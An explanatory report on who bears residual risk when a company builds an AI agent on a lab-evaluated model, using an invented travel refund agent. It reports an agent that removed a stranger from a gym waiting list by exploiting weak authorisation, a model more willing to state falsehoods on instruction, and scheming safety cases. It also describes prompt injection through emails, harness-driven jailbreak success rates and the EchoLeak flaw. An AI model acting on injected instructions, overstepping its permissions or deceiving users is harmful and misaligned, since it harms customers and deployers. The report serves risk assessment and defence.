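# Who holds the residual risk when a company builds an AI agent on a model that a lab evaluated

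## What is residual risk, and who is in the supply chain of an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses steps toward a goal and carries them out through software tools, for example by sending messages, changing records or making payments. Building one usually involves two companies. A lab trains a general-purpose model, evaluates it and sells access to it. A second company, the assembler, combines that model with instructions, tools, data and permissions to make a working agent. The deployer is the company that uses the finished agent under its own authority, and it is often also the assembler. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* summarises a survey of 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, most of which ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families.

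The lab evaluated its model in its own test set-up, without the tools or customers of the company that built the agent (the assembler). The assembler cannot look inside the model or rerun most of the lab's tests. If the agent pays the wrong person or leaks a file, each company can blame the other's part of the work. Safeguards on both sides make such events rarer but do not rule them out. The risk that remains after these safeguards is the residual risk, and somebody holds it even if they don't know they do.

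### An invented refund agent

Later sections return to this example, which is fictional, including its figures. A travel company builds an agent to handle refund requests, using a model it accesses through a lab's paid interface. The agent handles 200,000 requests a year. It reads customers' emails, can change bookings and stored customer files, and can pay out up to €500 without anyone's approval. The company pays the lab €180,000 a year, or 90 cents a request.

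Suppose the agent wrongly grants one request in a thousand. That makes 200 mistakes a year and, if each one reaches the €500 limit, a loss of €100,000. At 360 such mistakes, or fewer than two per thousand requests, the loss equals the lab's annual fee. The limit applies only to a single payment, so it does not cap the harm when the agent cancels the wrong family's flights or sends one customer's file to another customer.

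### Agents and their configurations

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by the lab that makes the Claude models, describes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until the task is complete or it needs human input. The refund agent might read an email, look up the booking, check the fare rules, attempt a payment, find that the card has expired, and write to the customer for another. Nobody scripted that order of steps. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The travel company decides that valid claims get paid, and the agent works out how to pay them. The company therefore cannot list in advance everything the agent will do.

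The configuration is the exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory and data that makes up the deployed agent. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) offers a strict test in which a manifest lists the components with a digital fingerprint of each, and the running agent counts as the declared one only if every fingerprint matches. By that test, the travel company has a new configuration as soon as it edits one sentence of the instructions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes a fuller record that includes the exact software release, the identifier and version of each model, the list of tools, and the extent of file and network access. It also warns that if the system writes its own record and the agent can switch off an approval step, the record may omit that change.

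This much care makes sense because so much of an agent's behaviour comes from its configuration. According to Anthropic, an attacker can exploit even a well-trained model through a poorly configured harness (the instructions and guardrails around it), an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. A lab has an interest in that view because it directs attention to its customers' choices. But Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), who have no model to sell, agree. They argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only within a particular agent design, set of tools and operating environment. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) goes further and reports that, in its data, the choice of model mattered far less than a configuration decision that the firm had probably never consciously made. That finding concerns firms with few resources and may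 not apply to a bank with its own engineers. For financial firms, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) takes the middle position that strong results for the model can reduce what an institution has to demonstrate about its deployment, but cannot replace evidence about the deployment as the institution configured it.

### What remains after the safeguards

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment", wording it takes from ISO Guide 73, an international vocabulary of risk management. NIST's security glossary also has an entry for *residual risk*, with several near-identical definitions. One is more useful because it subtracts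 only risk responses that somebody has both documented and performed. If the travel company's policy promises a staff review of suspicious refunds and the review never takes place, the residual risk is as large as before.

For the refund agent, treatment might include the €500 limit, a log of every action, a filter on incoming emails and a block on bulk exports of customer files. Some false claims will still succeed. Some emails will contain a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material the agent reads that it follows against its owner's wishes, and a few of those will get past the filter. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that some risk always remains, however carefully an organisation chooses what to use agents for and limits what they can do.

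An assembler has particular trouble estimating how much risk remains. NIST notes that the developer of a component may measure risk in ways that do not match its customer's, or may not disclose how it measured, and that a risk nobody has measured may be high or low. A case study published by IMDA describes a version of this problem at the drugmaker MSD, which had agents built into its suppliers' software. Each supplier would have tested its agent within its own platform, but perhaps not the actions that crossed from one platform to another. MSD now confines each of these agents to its supplier's platform by default, which contains the residual risk but also limits what the agents can do.

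### Four ways to hold a risk

Official guidance gives two answers to who holds residual risk. NIST says it falls directly on end users and other affected people and communities. IMDA says the organisation that deploys the agent has to judge whether the risk is tolerable and whether to accept it. These answers are compatible because "holding" a risk can mean at least four things.

In the plainest sense, whoever suffers the loss holds the risk, even if they never agreed to anything. Examples are the traveller whose file leaks and the company whose money goes to a fraudster.

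A legal duty to pay compensation can move a loss from one party to another. *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes how a Canadian tribunal made a national airline pay a customer $812.02 after the airline's chatbot contradicted its bereavement policy. The customer bore the loss until the ruling shifted it to the airline.

A company may also have to answer to a regulator, which can demand explanations, order changes or impose a fine even if no customer lost money. Compensating every victim does not necessarily end the matter. Reed and colleagues want regulation to reach further up the supply chain, toward developers and integrators, but they would still hold the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible.

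Formal acceptance happens inside an organisation, when a named manager reviews the residual risk and signs that the company will run the agent anyway. The decision depends on what NIST calls risk tolerance, the readiness to bear a risk in order to achieve one's objectives. The signature settles who must later explain the decision, but it doesn't change the position of the traveller, who has not agreed to bear the risk.

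A single incident can spread these burdens across several people. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email leads the refund agent to send a customer's file to a stranger. The customer suffers the exposure. The travel company may owe compensation and have to answer to the data protection authority. The head of customer service, who approved the launch, has to account for the incident within the company. The lab's model followed the hidden instruction, but the lab may not hold the risk in any of the four senses unless a law or contract assigns it to the lab.

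### Who is in the chain

Different documents use different names for the parties. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm this report calls the assembler, and EU law has its own definitions of "provider" and "deployer". The table describes each role by what that party can typically see and change.

| Party | In the refund example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | The company that supplies the model | Training, internal test results, known weaknesses; little of the customer's use | The model, its built-in safeguards, its documentation |
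| Cloud or agent platform | The host of the agent's software, which may be the lab itself | Access and activity on its own systems | Separation between customers, access controls, safeguards on running tools |
| Tool supplier | A payment service or booking database | Requests to its own tool | What the tool accepts |
| Assembler | The travel company, as builder | The configuration and its own tests; not the inside of the model | Instructions, tools, permissions, memory, choice of model |
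| Deployer | The travel company, as operator | Daily use, complaints, losses | The agent's tasks, approval limits, staffing, whether to run it at all |
| User | A traveller who asks for a refund | The agent's replies | Their own requests |
| Person harmed | Possibly a traveller who never wrote to the agent | Often only the damage | Almost nothing beforehand |

Nobody in the table sees the whole system. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from the firm at the end of the chain. Suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the way the parts interact and appear only in use. This last problem is the hardest to fix, because it would remain even if every supplier disclosed everything it knew.

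A deployer that buys a ready-made agent may see less safety information than one that builds its own. Of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing. The index covers public, general-purpose products, so it has no figures for purpose-built agents like the travel company's.

CoSAI proposes breaking an AI system into components and naming exactly one accountable party for each. In its example, which is close to the refund agent, a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and exposes personal data from a connected database. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for isolation between its customers, the application developer for input checks and controls on data access, and the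 deploying organisation for classifying its data and responding to the incident. CoSAI expects that without this division, the model provider would blame the configuration, the cloud provider would blame its customer, and the application team would blame the model's limits.

That is a sensible way to decide who repairs what, but it is less useful when a harm arises between components and each layer did roughly what its owner intended. CoSAI also departs from its own rule for the most autonomous agents, where the agent platform shares accountability with the application developer.

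One company often fills several of these roles. The travel company is both assembler and deployer, a combination IMDA uses to illustrate overlapping roles. Anthropic is a lab and, with its coding agent Claude Code, also an assembler. If the travel company licensed its refund agent to a hotel chain, it would remain the assembler and the hotel chain would become the deployer. A separate deployer like the hotel chain could try to recover a loss from the assembler. When the travel company deploys the agent itself, it has no separate assembler to claim against, so it would have to seek any contribution to the loss from its suppliers, mainly the lab.

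### Handback

This report uses "handback" to mean passing a loss, a defect or a duty from the assembler back to the lab. The term has no settled legal meaning. The travel company hands back a loss if it pays travellers €40,000 after the model fails and recovers €25,000 of that from the lab. It hands back a defect if it reports that a certain kind of email fools the model and the lab then fixes the model. It hands back a duty if the lab agrees to run the company's refund scenarios on each new model version before release. A recovered payment reduces the company's loss but does not help a traveller whose file has already reached a stranger. How much the company can recover depends on the law and on its contract with the lab, including any liability cap, which limits how much one party can claim from the other.

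## How much of the lab's evaluation still holds for the finished agent?

A lab that releases a model usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the lab's tests and their results. The travel company will want to rely on the system card when it builds the refund agent, but only some of the results will hold for the agent.

### What the lab measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, for example, covers a single model, which Anthropic sells with stricter safeguards as Fable and looser ones as Mythos. Most of the results come from the final snapshot, the last copy of the model saved during training. Each result therefore applies to the exact version that was tested.

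An evaluation result also depends on the test set-up. In its basic refusal test, Anthropic sent the model single harmful requests in seven languages, across 16 areas of its usage policy, and counted the replies that didn't help with the harm. It ran the test once without instructions and once with the instructions from its own chat product, claude.ai. Neither run included the additional filters that Anthropic applies in production. The refund agent matches neither set-up because it uses instructions that the travel company wrote.

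The lab also chooses which harms to test for. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two thresholds. It judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon but, with some uncertainty, that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Labs should test for these harms, but the travel company's everyday problem is a refund that breaks its fare rules, and no lab tests for that. If the agent wrongly grants one refund request in a thousand, the company can learn this only from its own tests.

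Anthropic also acknowledges gaps in the areas it did evaluate. Its automated audit of the model's behaviour gave fairly little coverage to very long tasks and settings with several agents. Its search for misaligned behaviour focused much more on the model in a variety of set-ups than on particular products.

### What each change can undo

*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. In most model tests, the model only writes an answer and cannot change anything in its environment, such as a file or a customer record. A company that builds an agent on the model replaces the lab's harness and environment, and sometimes the model changes as well.

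**Instructions** affect how often a model refuses harmful requests. With no instructions, 94.67% of Fable 5.1's replies to harmful requests were harmless, compared with 99.53% with the claude.ai instructions. Anthropic reported a similar improvement for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. An assembler that writes its own instructions cannot claim the better figure, and its agent can do worse than the model with no instructions. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to say something false when instructed to, if it judged the falsehood to be low in harm. If a travel company told its agent to describe every fare as non-refundable, the lab's honesty results might no longer hold for that agent.

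**Tools** let the model do harm without anyone making a harmful request. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked a personal agent running on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It removed the person at the front of the queue and then could not restore the place. Lu and Bengio attribute this both to the model, which pursued the goal by improper means, and to the software's weak authorisation. A refund agent connected to a booking system with the same flaw could cancel strangers' flights. The lab's refusal rate does not measure that risk, because the user's request is harmless.

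**Permissions** determine whose records a mistake can reach. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) found that, in most of the configurations it covered, agents did worst at staying within the resources they were authorized to use. They tended to choose a reasonable tool but use it on the wrong resource. The refund agent might be right to open a customer file but open the wrong customer's. A lab result showing that the model picks suitable tools would still be true, but it would be of little use in assessing this risk.

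**Memory** undermines results from tests that start from a clean state. *HarnessRisk* (2026), which covers 14 combinations of model and harness, resets the workspace and all stored state before each of its 128 cases. This is good experimental practice, but a deployed agent with memory is not reset between tasks. If a fraudster persuades it to record that a customer is exempt from the fare rules, the false note can affect refunds for weeks.

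**Retrieved data** includes text written by outsiders, so it bears on every result about prompt injection and privacy. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since patched it.

**Fine-tuning**, or further training on the assembler's own examples, produces a model that the lab did not test. Refusals are especially vulnerable to it because they depend on training. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" variant of its model with reduced training against harm. In a simulated social-media campaign to suppress votes, this variant had a median score of 29.5 out of 32, while the fully trained model refused to take part. Training on a few thousand refund emails is much milder and may do no damage, but the lab's refusal figures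 don't show that it is harmless.

Users differ in how hard they test an agent's limits. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that Anthropic set up to run a vending machine. An improved version performed much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A lab's results with friendly or simulated users may be a poor guide to how an agent will handle money when it deals with strangers.

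**Updates** can make the whole system card out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the card for version 5.1. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, warns of a few differences in the new version's behavior and includes a section on instructions written for earlier models. The safeguards around a model can also change without any action by the assembler. In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the lab had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. That change might affect an agent at a laboratory supplier but would hardly affect a refund agent.

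### Experiments with the same model in different systems

*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) compares bare models with agents in chemistry. The researchers placed four GPT models in five existing harnesses for scientific work. They gave each bare model and each resulting agent the same 50 harmful requests and measured how often it gave harmful help. In one condition, they sent each request as written three times. In another, an automated attacker reworded each request based on the model's earlier replies. The table shows the attacker's success rates.

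| Model | On its own | Inside the five harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2% | 8–30% |

An assembler that had seen only the 2% result for GPT-5.5 would have badly misjudged all five agents. Even without an attacker, one harness raised GPT-5.2's rate of harmful help from 2% to 72%. The same harness made no difference to GPT-6-Luna when it received the requests as written, and another harness left all four models at or slightly below their original rates. With 50 requests, a single answer moves a result by two points. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once and used GPT-5.5 for all three judges that graded the answers. These limitations could not plausibly explain a jump from 2% to 60%. Lee and colleagues do not yet know which part of a harness causes the change, so an assembler cannot just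 leave that part out.

A much larger experiment gave a less worrying result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) scored 60,112 answers from six models on tests of bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, or harnesses. One scaffold alternated reasoning with actions, and another used several agents. These two each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had chosen in advance as equivalent to no change. The third, map-reduce, split each task into pieces, had the model work on them separately and combined the answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one additional bad answer in every 14.

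Part of that apparent loss of safety came from a change in what the test measured. The splitting step removed the multiple-choice options from most of the pieces, and Gringras found that the change from multiple-choice to open questions could by itself move a score by 5 to 20 points. The effect also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, even though two of the three scaffolds had almost no average effect.

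The two studies are compatible if a new harness weakens a model's resistance to a determined attacker more than it worsens the model's handling of ordinary questions. Gringras's tests included no attacker, and none of them let an agent move money or alter a record. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also found that the harness affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. If that holds beyond coding agents, a company cannot avoid the problem by buying a stronger model.

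Prompt injection matters most for the refund agent, and Anthropic gives several results on it for the same model, Fable 5.1. The figures are the percentages of attack attempts that succeeded. The safeguards in the last column are filters that look for injected instructions. For web browsing, they also include a check on the agent's actions.

| Test | Without injection safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|
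| Fixed attacks from public competitions, first attempt | 0.1% | not given |
| Controlling a computer through its screen, automated attacker | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, attacks first developed against an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% |

An assembler that asks for this model's injection rate could get any answer from 0% to 57%. Anthropic regards the high figures as stress tests because the automated attackers had trained on the same scenarios they then attacked. Anthropic runs the filters in many of its products, but an assembler has to find out whether its own access includes them.

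When one of Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber or biology content blocks a request, an older model can answer in place of Fable 5.1. In the first coding test, that older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. A company that records "Fable 5.1" as its model may therefore be wrong about part of its traffic.

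Even the ranking of models can change with the task. Without the injection filters, attacks in the first coding test had a success rate of 0.3% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.68% against Claude Opus 5. In the screen-control test, Sonnet 5 did worse, with a rate of 2.25% compared with 0.18% for Opus 5. The fallback model explains much of the difference in coding, but a customer choosing between the two models would face the same fallback.

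### What carries over, and on what assumptions

The lab's findings about the limits of a model's dangerous knowledge carry over best. If a model cannot replace a rare weapons expert, giving it access to a booking database won't change that. Some of the lab's tests use the model without safeguards, or the helpful-only variant, so those results don't depend on refusals, which an assembler might alter. Carrying the findings over assumes that the configuration doesn't supply the missing ability, which is a safe assumption for a travel company but a weaker one for a chemistry firm. On a set of hard science questions, GPT-5.2 scored 62% alone and 70% inside one of the harnesses that Lee and colleagues tested.

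Refusal rates carry over on stricter assumptions. The request must reach the model whole and in roughly the form the lab tested, the assembler's instructions must not work against refusal, and the weights must be unchanged. Gringras's two near-zero results are the best evidence that refusals and similar behaviours can persist in an ordinary harness under these conditions. Language also matters. Anthropic ran its refusal test in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, so its percentages do not strictly apply to the emails a European travel company will receive in German, Spanish and Italian.

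Success rates for prompt injection carry over least, because they depend on the tools, the attacker and the safeguards. A low rate is still a reason to prefer a model for the kind of work the lab tested.

A company building an agent can reasonably put more trust in a weakness the lab reports than in a strength. If the lab has found that a certain kind of request gets past the model, the company should assume that it will get past the agent too until its own tests show otherwise. If the agent's configuration turns out to block such requests, the company will only have taken some unnecessary precautions, whereas relying on a strength the agent doesn't share could lose a customer's file.

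### Few audits examine the whole system

Research on AI audits has also concentrated on the model. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, and included 58 of them in their review. They cite a 2025 count by Rismani and colleagues, in which over 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

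The 58 documents cover three kinds of connection, and the refund agent has all three. Components within a system have to work together, so that an email, for example, reaches the model with its attachments. A system also has to fit its surroundings, which for the travel company include the staff who handle complaints. Finally, one AI system may feed into another, as when a general-purpose model becomes part of a specialised product. Davis and colleagues found that auditors often assess those two systems separately instead of testing them together.

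Many of the documents also treat a measurement of the model as a measurement of the system. One study set out to audit systems that classify skin cancer but measured only the model's performance, such as its sensitivity. A travel company would make the same error if it told its board that its refund agent refuses 99.53% of harmful requests, when that rate was measured on the model alone.

The review's searches took place in November 2024, before the agent benchmarks described above, so system-level testing has probably become more common since. Nearly two-thirds of its 58 documents propose a way to audit or describe one in theory, without applying an existing method, so people have carried out fewer audits of whole systems than a reader might infer from that total.

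### Hidden instructions in the refund agent's email

Suppose that 200 of the travel company's 200,000 yearly requests contain hidden instructions, and that each of these attacks has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.01, or 2 a year. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

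If the company then adds a tool that opens attachments and the success rate rises to 5%, the expected number of successes becomes 10 a year, and at least one is almost certain. The model hasn't changed, and every figure in the lab's system card is as accurate as before.

Both rates are assumptions, but plausible ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. Participants could read the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, so the paper treats the results as an upper bound for single attempts, not as real-world frequencies. The models date from 2025, and newer ones resist such attacks better. Still, when Anthropic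 reduced the success rate for attacks on its browser extension to about 1%, it wrote that this "still represents meaningful risk".

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that attempts are independent. In Anthropic's first coding test, 9.26% of all attempts succeeded, yet all 200 attempts failed in 9 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, all 200 would fail in a given scenario less than once in a hundred million times. Some scenarios were evidently far easier to attack than others. The refund agent is in effect a single scenario, so its rate could be close to zero or well above the lab's average. The company can find out only by attacking its own agent, and a later section calculates how many tests that takes.

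Attempts can also resemble each other. In the extreme case, all 200 emails are copies of one text that has a 1% chance of always working and a 99% chance of never working. The expected number of successes is still 2, but the chance of any success is 1% instead of 87%, and if the text works, the company suffers 200 successful attacks in one year. Real attackers also learn from their attempts. A fraudster whose first email produces a refund will send more, and one whose email fails can try another wording. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. On a selected set of the attacks, a single try produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, and ten tries produced nearly all of them for most models. Fable 5.1 held up far better on its own benchmark, where the chance of a success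 was 1.0% after 15 attempts, but repeated attempts still raised the rate tenfold.

The money lost to successful attacks looks small next to the €100,000 that ordinary mistakes could cost. If each success yields one payment of €500, two cost €1,000 a year and ten cost €5,000. A leaked customer file would add to the loss from attacks. Even if the lab's injection rate carried over exactly, it would cover only how often an attack succeeds, while the cost of each success depends on the permissions the travel company chose.

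## What should the lab tell the company that builds on its model?

The travel company can test its own refund agent, but it depends on the lab for other facts, such as which attacks the lab already knows about, whether the company's account includes the injection filters, and which model serves as the fallback. EU law requires labs to tell their customers some things, and labs disclose more in system cards, but these sources still leave out much of what the builder of an ordinary agent needs to know.

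### The EU duty to inform

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires a lab to keep two sets of documents about each general-purpose model (European Commission, *Article 53*, as amended to July 2026). The first covers how the lab trained and tested the model, including "the results of its evaluation". The AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, and national authorities can ask for it. The second is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, and it must give them a "good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The Act therefore does not expressly require the lab to give its evaluation results to the travel company.

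The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the least that customers must receive:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence
- the release date, methods of distribution and relevant software versions
- the architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model)
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
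- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and what integration requires
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the lab curated it

The list omits test results, known weaknesses and failure rates. The travel company could receive every item on it and still not know how often a hidden instruction in an email succeeds.

The list is only a minimum, though, and the lab must also meet the broader requirement of a "good understanding". A customer could argue that it can't understand a model's limitations without knowing how often the model fails at relevant tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this argument some support, because they base the duty on the customer's need to integrate the model and meet its own obligations. But the guidelines are not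 binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Labs can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the relevant part of which is on the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* page. The code comes with a *Model Documentation Form* that shows who receives each item. Customers get the model's name, its intended uses and the types of training data. The AI Office can also get the main steps of training, the reasons for design choices and the methods for finding bias in the data. The form has no line for evaluation results. Authorities get evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint or the address of the service. Customers do not, although a company could use this evidence to record its exact configuration.

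For an assembler, the code's most useful promise is that labs that sign it will give customers additional information on request. The customer must need the information to understand the model's limitations for its own system or to comply with the Act, and the lab must normally answer within 14 days. The travel company could ask whether its access includes the injection filters, which model serves as the fallback, and how often attacks succeeded in German emails. The lab should be able to answer the first two questions right away. It may have no answer to the third, because the promise does not oblige it to run a new test.

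A lab can also refuse to reveal trade secrets. If it releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with the weights and other technical details public, Article 53 exempts it from both sets of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The travel company could switch to a small open model to save its €180,000 fee and could then inspect the weights, but the developer might not have to explain them.

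### What system cards add

System cards contain the kind of evidence that the EU list omits. The card for Anthropic's newest model, reviewed in the blogger Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), begins its evaluations with catastrophic risks and covers agent safety, including prompt injection, in its fifth section. OpenAI added prompt-injection results to its card for GPT-5.6 in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), few attacks succeeded when typed into the chat, but more succeeded when they arrived through tools and outside content. The refund agent receives customers' emails as outside content, so the travel company should plan for the higher success rate.

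Labs often report safety as an improvement over their last model. OpenAI reports in its overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model handles harmful requests in agentic settings, such as requests to commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did. That comparison helps a customer decide whether to upgrade, but a customer estimating its losses needs to know how often the new model still handles such requests unsafely.

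Cards also change after publication. The Astra card's change log shows that OpenAI (2026) corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier test. A week later, it added an appendix on a new line of always-on agents that run on the same model. Keeping a change log is good practice, but a company that saved the card on launch day now has the wrong health benchmark scores on file.

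| What the travel company wants to know | EU minimum list | Current system cards |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks and systems the model suits | Included | Partly, through the choice of tests |
| How often hidden instructions succeed | Not included | Rates for the lab's own set-ups |
| How often the agent will break the fare rules | Not included | Not included; the company has to measure it |
| What the company must do for the lab's results to hold | Technical requirements and acceptable uses only | Test conditions, but no list of duties |
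| Whether a new version changes any of this | The lab must keep its documents up to date | A new or corrected card |

### Catastrophic harm and everyday harm

Cards put catastrophic risk first because of the labs' frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on what dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if a model has them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's framework as covering misuse, AI research done by AI, and misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Most of the expected loss from the refund agent comes from plain mistakes, which the framework leaves out and DeepMind discusses elsewhere.

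Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar focus. Its misalignment chapter includes four sub-claims about how far safeguards would prevent a catastrophe that began with known or context-dependent misalignment. Only one specifically covers use outside Anthropic, where the company considers a catastrophe less likely than in its own internal use.

A lab should answer whether its model could contribute to a catastrophe before it answers questions about refunds, because the first question matters a great deal to the public. But catastrophic losses are far larger than those an ordinary assembler faces. If the travel company's refund agent wrongly paid out €500 on every one of its 200,000 requests a year, the company would lose €100 million a year. It would take ten years to lose €1 billion, and the company would go bankrupt long before then.

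Even a company that cares about the catastrophic thresholds may find them hard to use. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that its newest model falls short of the second biology threshold, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have shown the model crossing it. A biotech firm building on the model would want to know how close the model is to that threshold.

### How other industries supply a part for an unknown system

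Manufacturers have long sold safety-critical parts to customers whose finished systems they never see. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) names three industrial standards that AI labs could learn from.

Under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, a supplier that sells a part as compliant provides a safety manual with it. For a pressure sensor, the manual would give the sensor's function, the ways it can fail, how often it fails, and the limits within which those figures hold. An engineer designing a chemical plant with that sensor then uses the failure rate in a calculation for the whole plant.

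ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, defines a "safety element out of context" as a part that its maker develops without a particular vehicle in mind. For example, a chip maker might assume that a separate timer in the car will restart the chip if it freezes. The chip maker writes this assumption down, and the carmaker has to check whether it holds. If the car has no such timer, the carmaker must add one or show that the car is safe without it.

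Under the railway signalling standard EN 50129, a product's maker sets safety application conditions that the railway using it must meet. For example, the maker of an axle counter, which detects trains by counting wheels into and out of a stretch of track, might require staff to confirm that the track is empty before they reset the counter. The railway then has to show that it meets this condition as part of its own safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe enough for its use.

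In all three arrangements, the supplier states what it assumed and the builder checks whether the assumption holds. This is harder to check for an AI model than for a sensor, because an engineer can measure whether a sensor stays within its temperature range, but nobody can list the emails that a model can safely read. Useful conditions for a model must therefore restrict what the agent can do after it reads something.

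### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues tested what a customer can do with the evidence that labs publish now. They mainly wanted to know whether managers understand the safety arguments they approve. In a 12-week role-play, four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy took part, some as the experts who build the argument and others as the manager who decides whether to approve it.

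The invented company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots. RobotCorp already has a safety case for human-written code, so the team had to address only the new risks from the agent. The risk of injury had to stay very low, and losses from the agent's faulty code had to stay below $10 million.

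Google DeepMind had published a safety case for one of these risks in 2025, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). RobotCorp tried to use it as a component safety case, which the builder of a larger system can rely on for a single part, but could not for three reasons.

DeepMind's claim covered only internal deployment, where it could assume the quality of its own oversight of the model. RobotCorp has different oversight. As Barrett and colleagues write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also reports that the reviewers could not tell whether "internal" included all of Google, with about 185,000 employees.

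DeepMind's case also addressed a level of harm far too high for RobotCorp. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Any plausible definition would be well above RobotCorp's limit. A model that cannot cause a $1 billion loss may still cause a $50 million loss, five times what RobotCorp would accept.

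Finally, nobody had answered some known objections to the case. DeepMind had listed some of these, and the reviewers found more. RobotCorp could not resolve them from outside DeepMind.

The team then changed its plan to limit use of the agent to product development staff, add controls on the code and the robots, and have its own safety argument expire after three months. If the model version changed, the agent could not add code until RobotCorp had checked the new version. Even with these changes, the chief executive could decide only whether to pay for more controls and evidence, not whether to deploy the agent.

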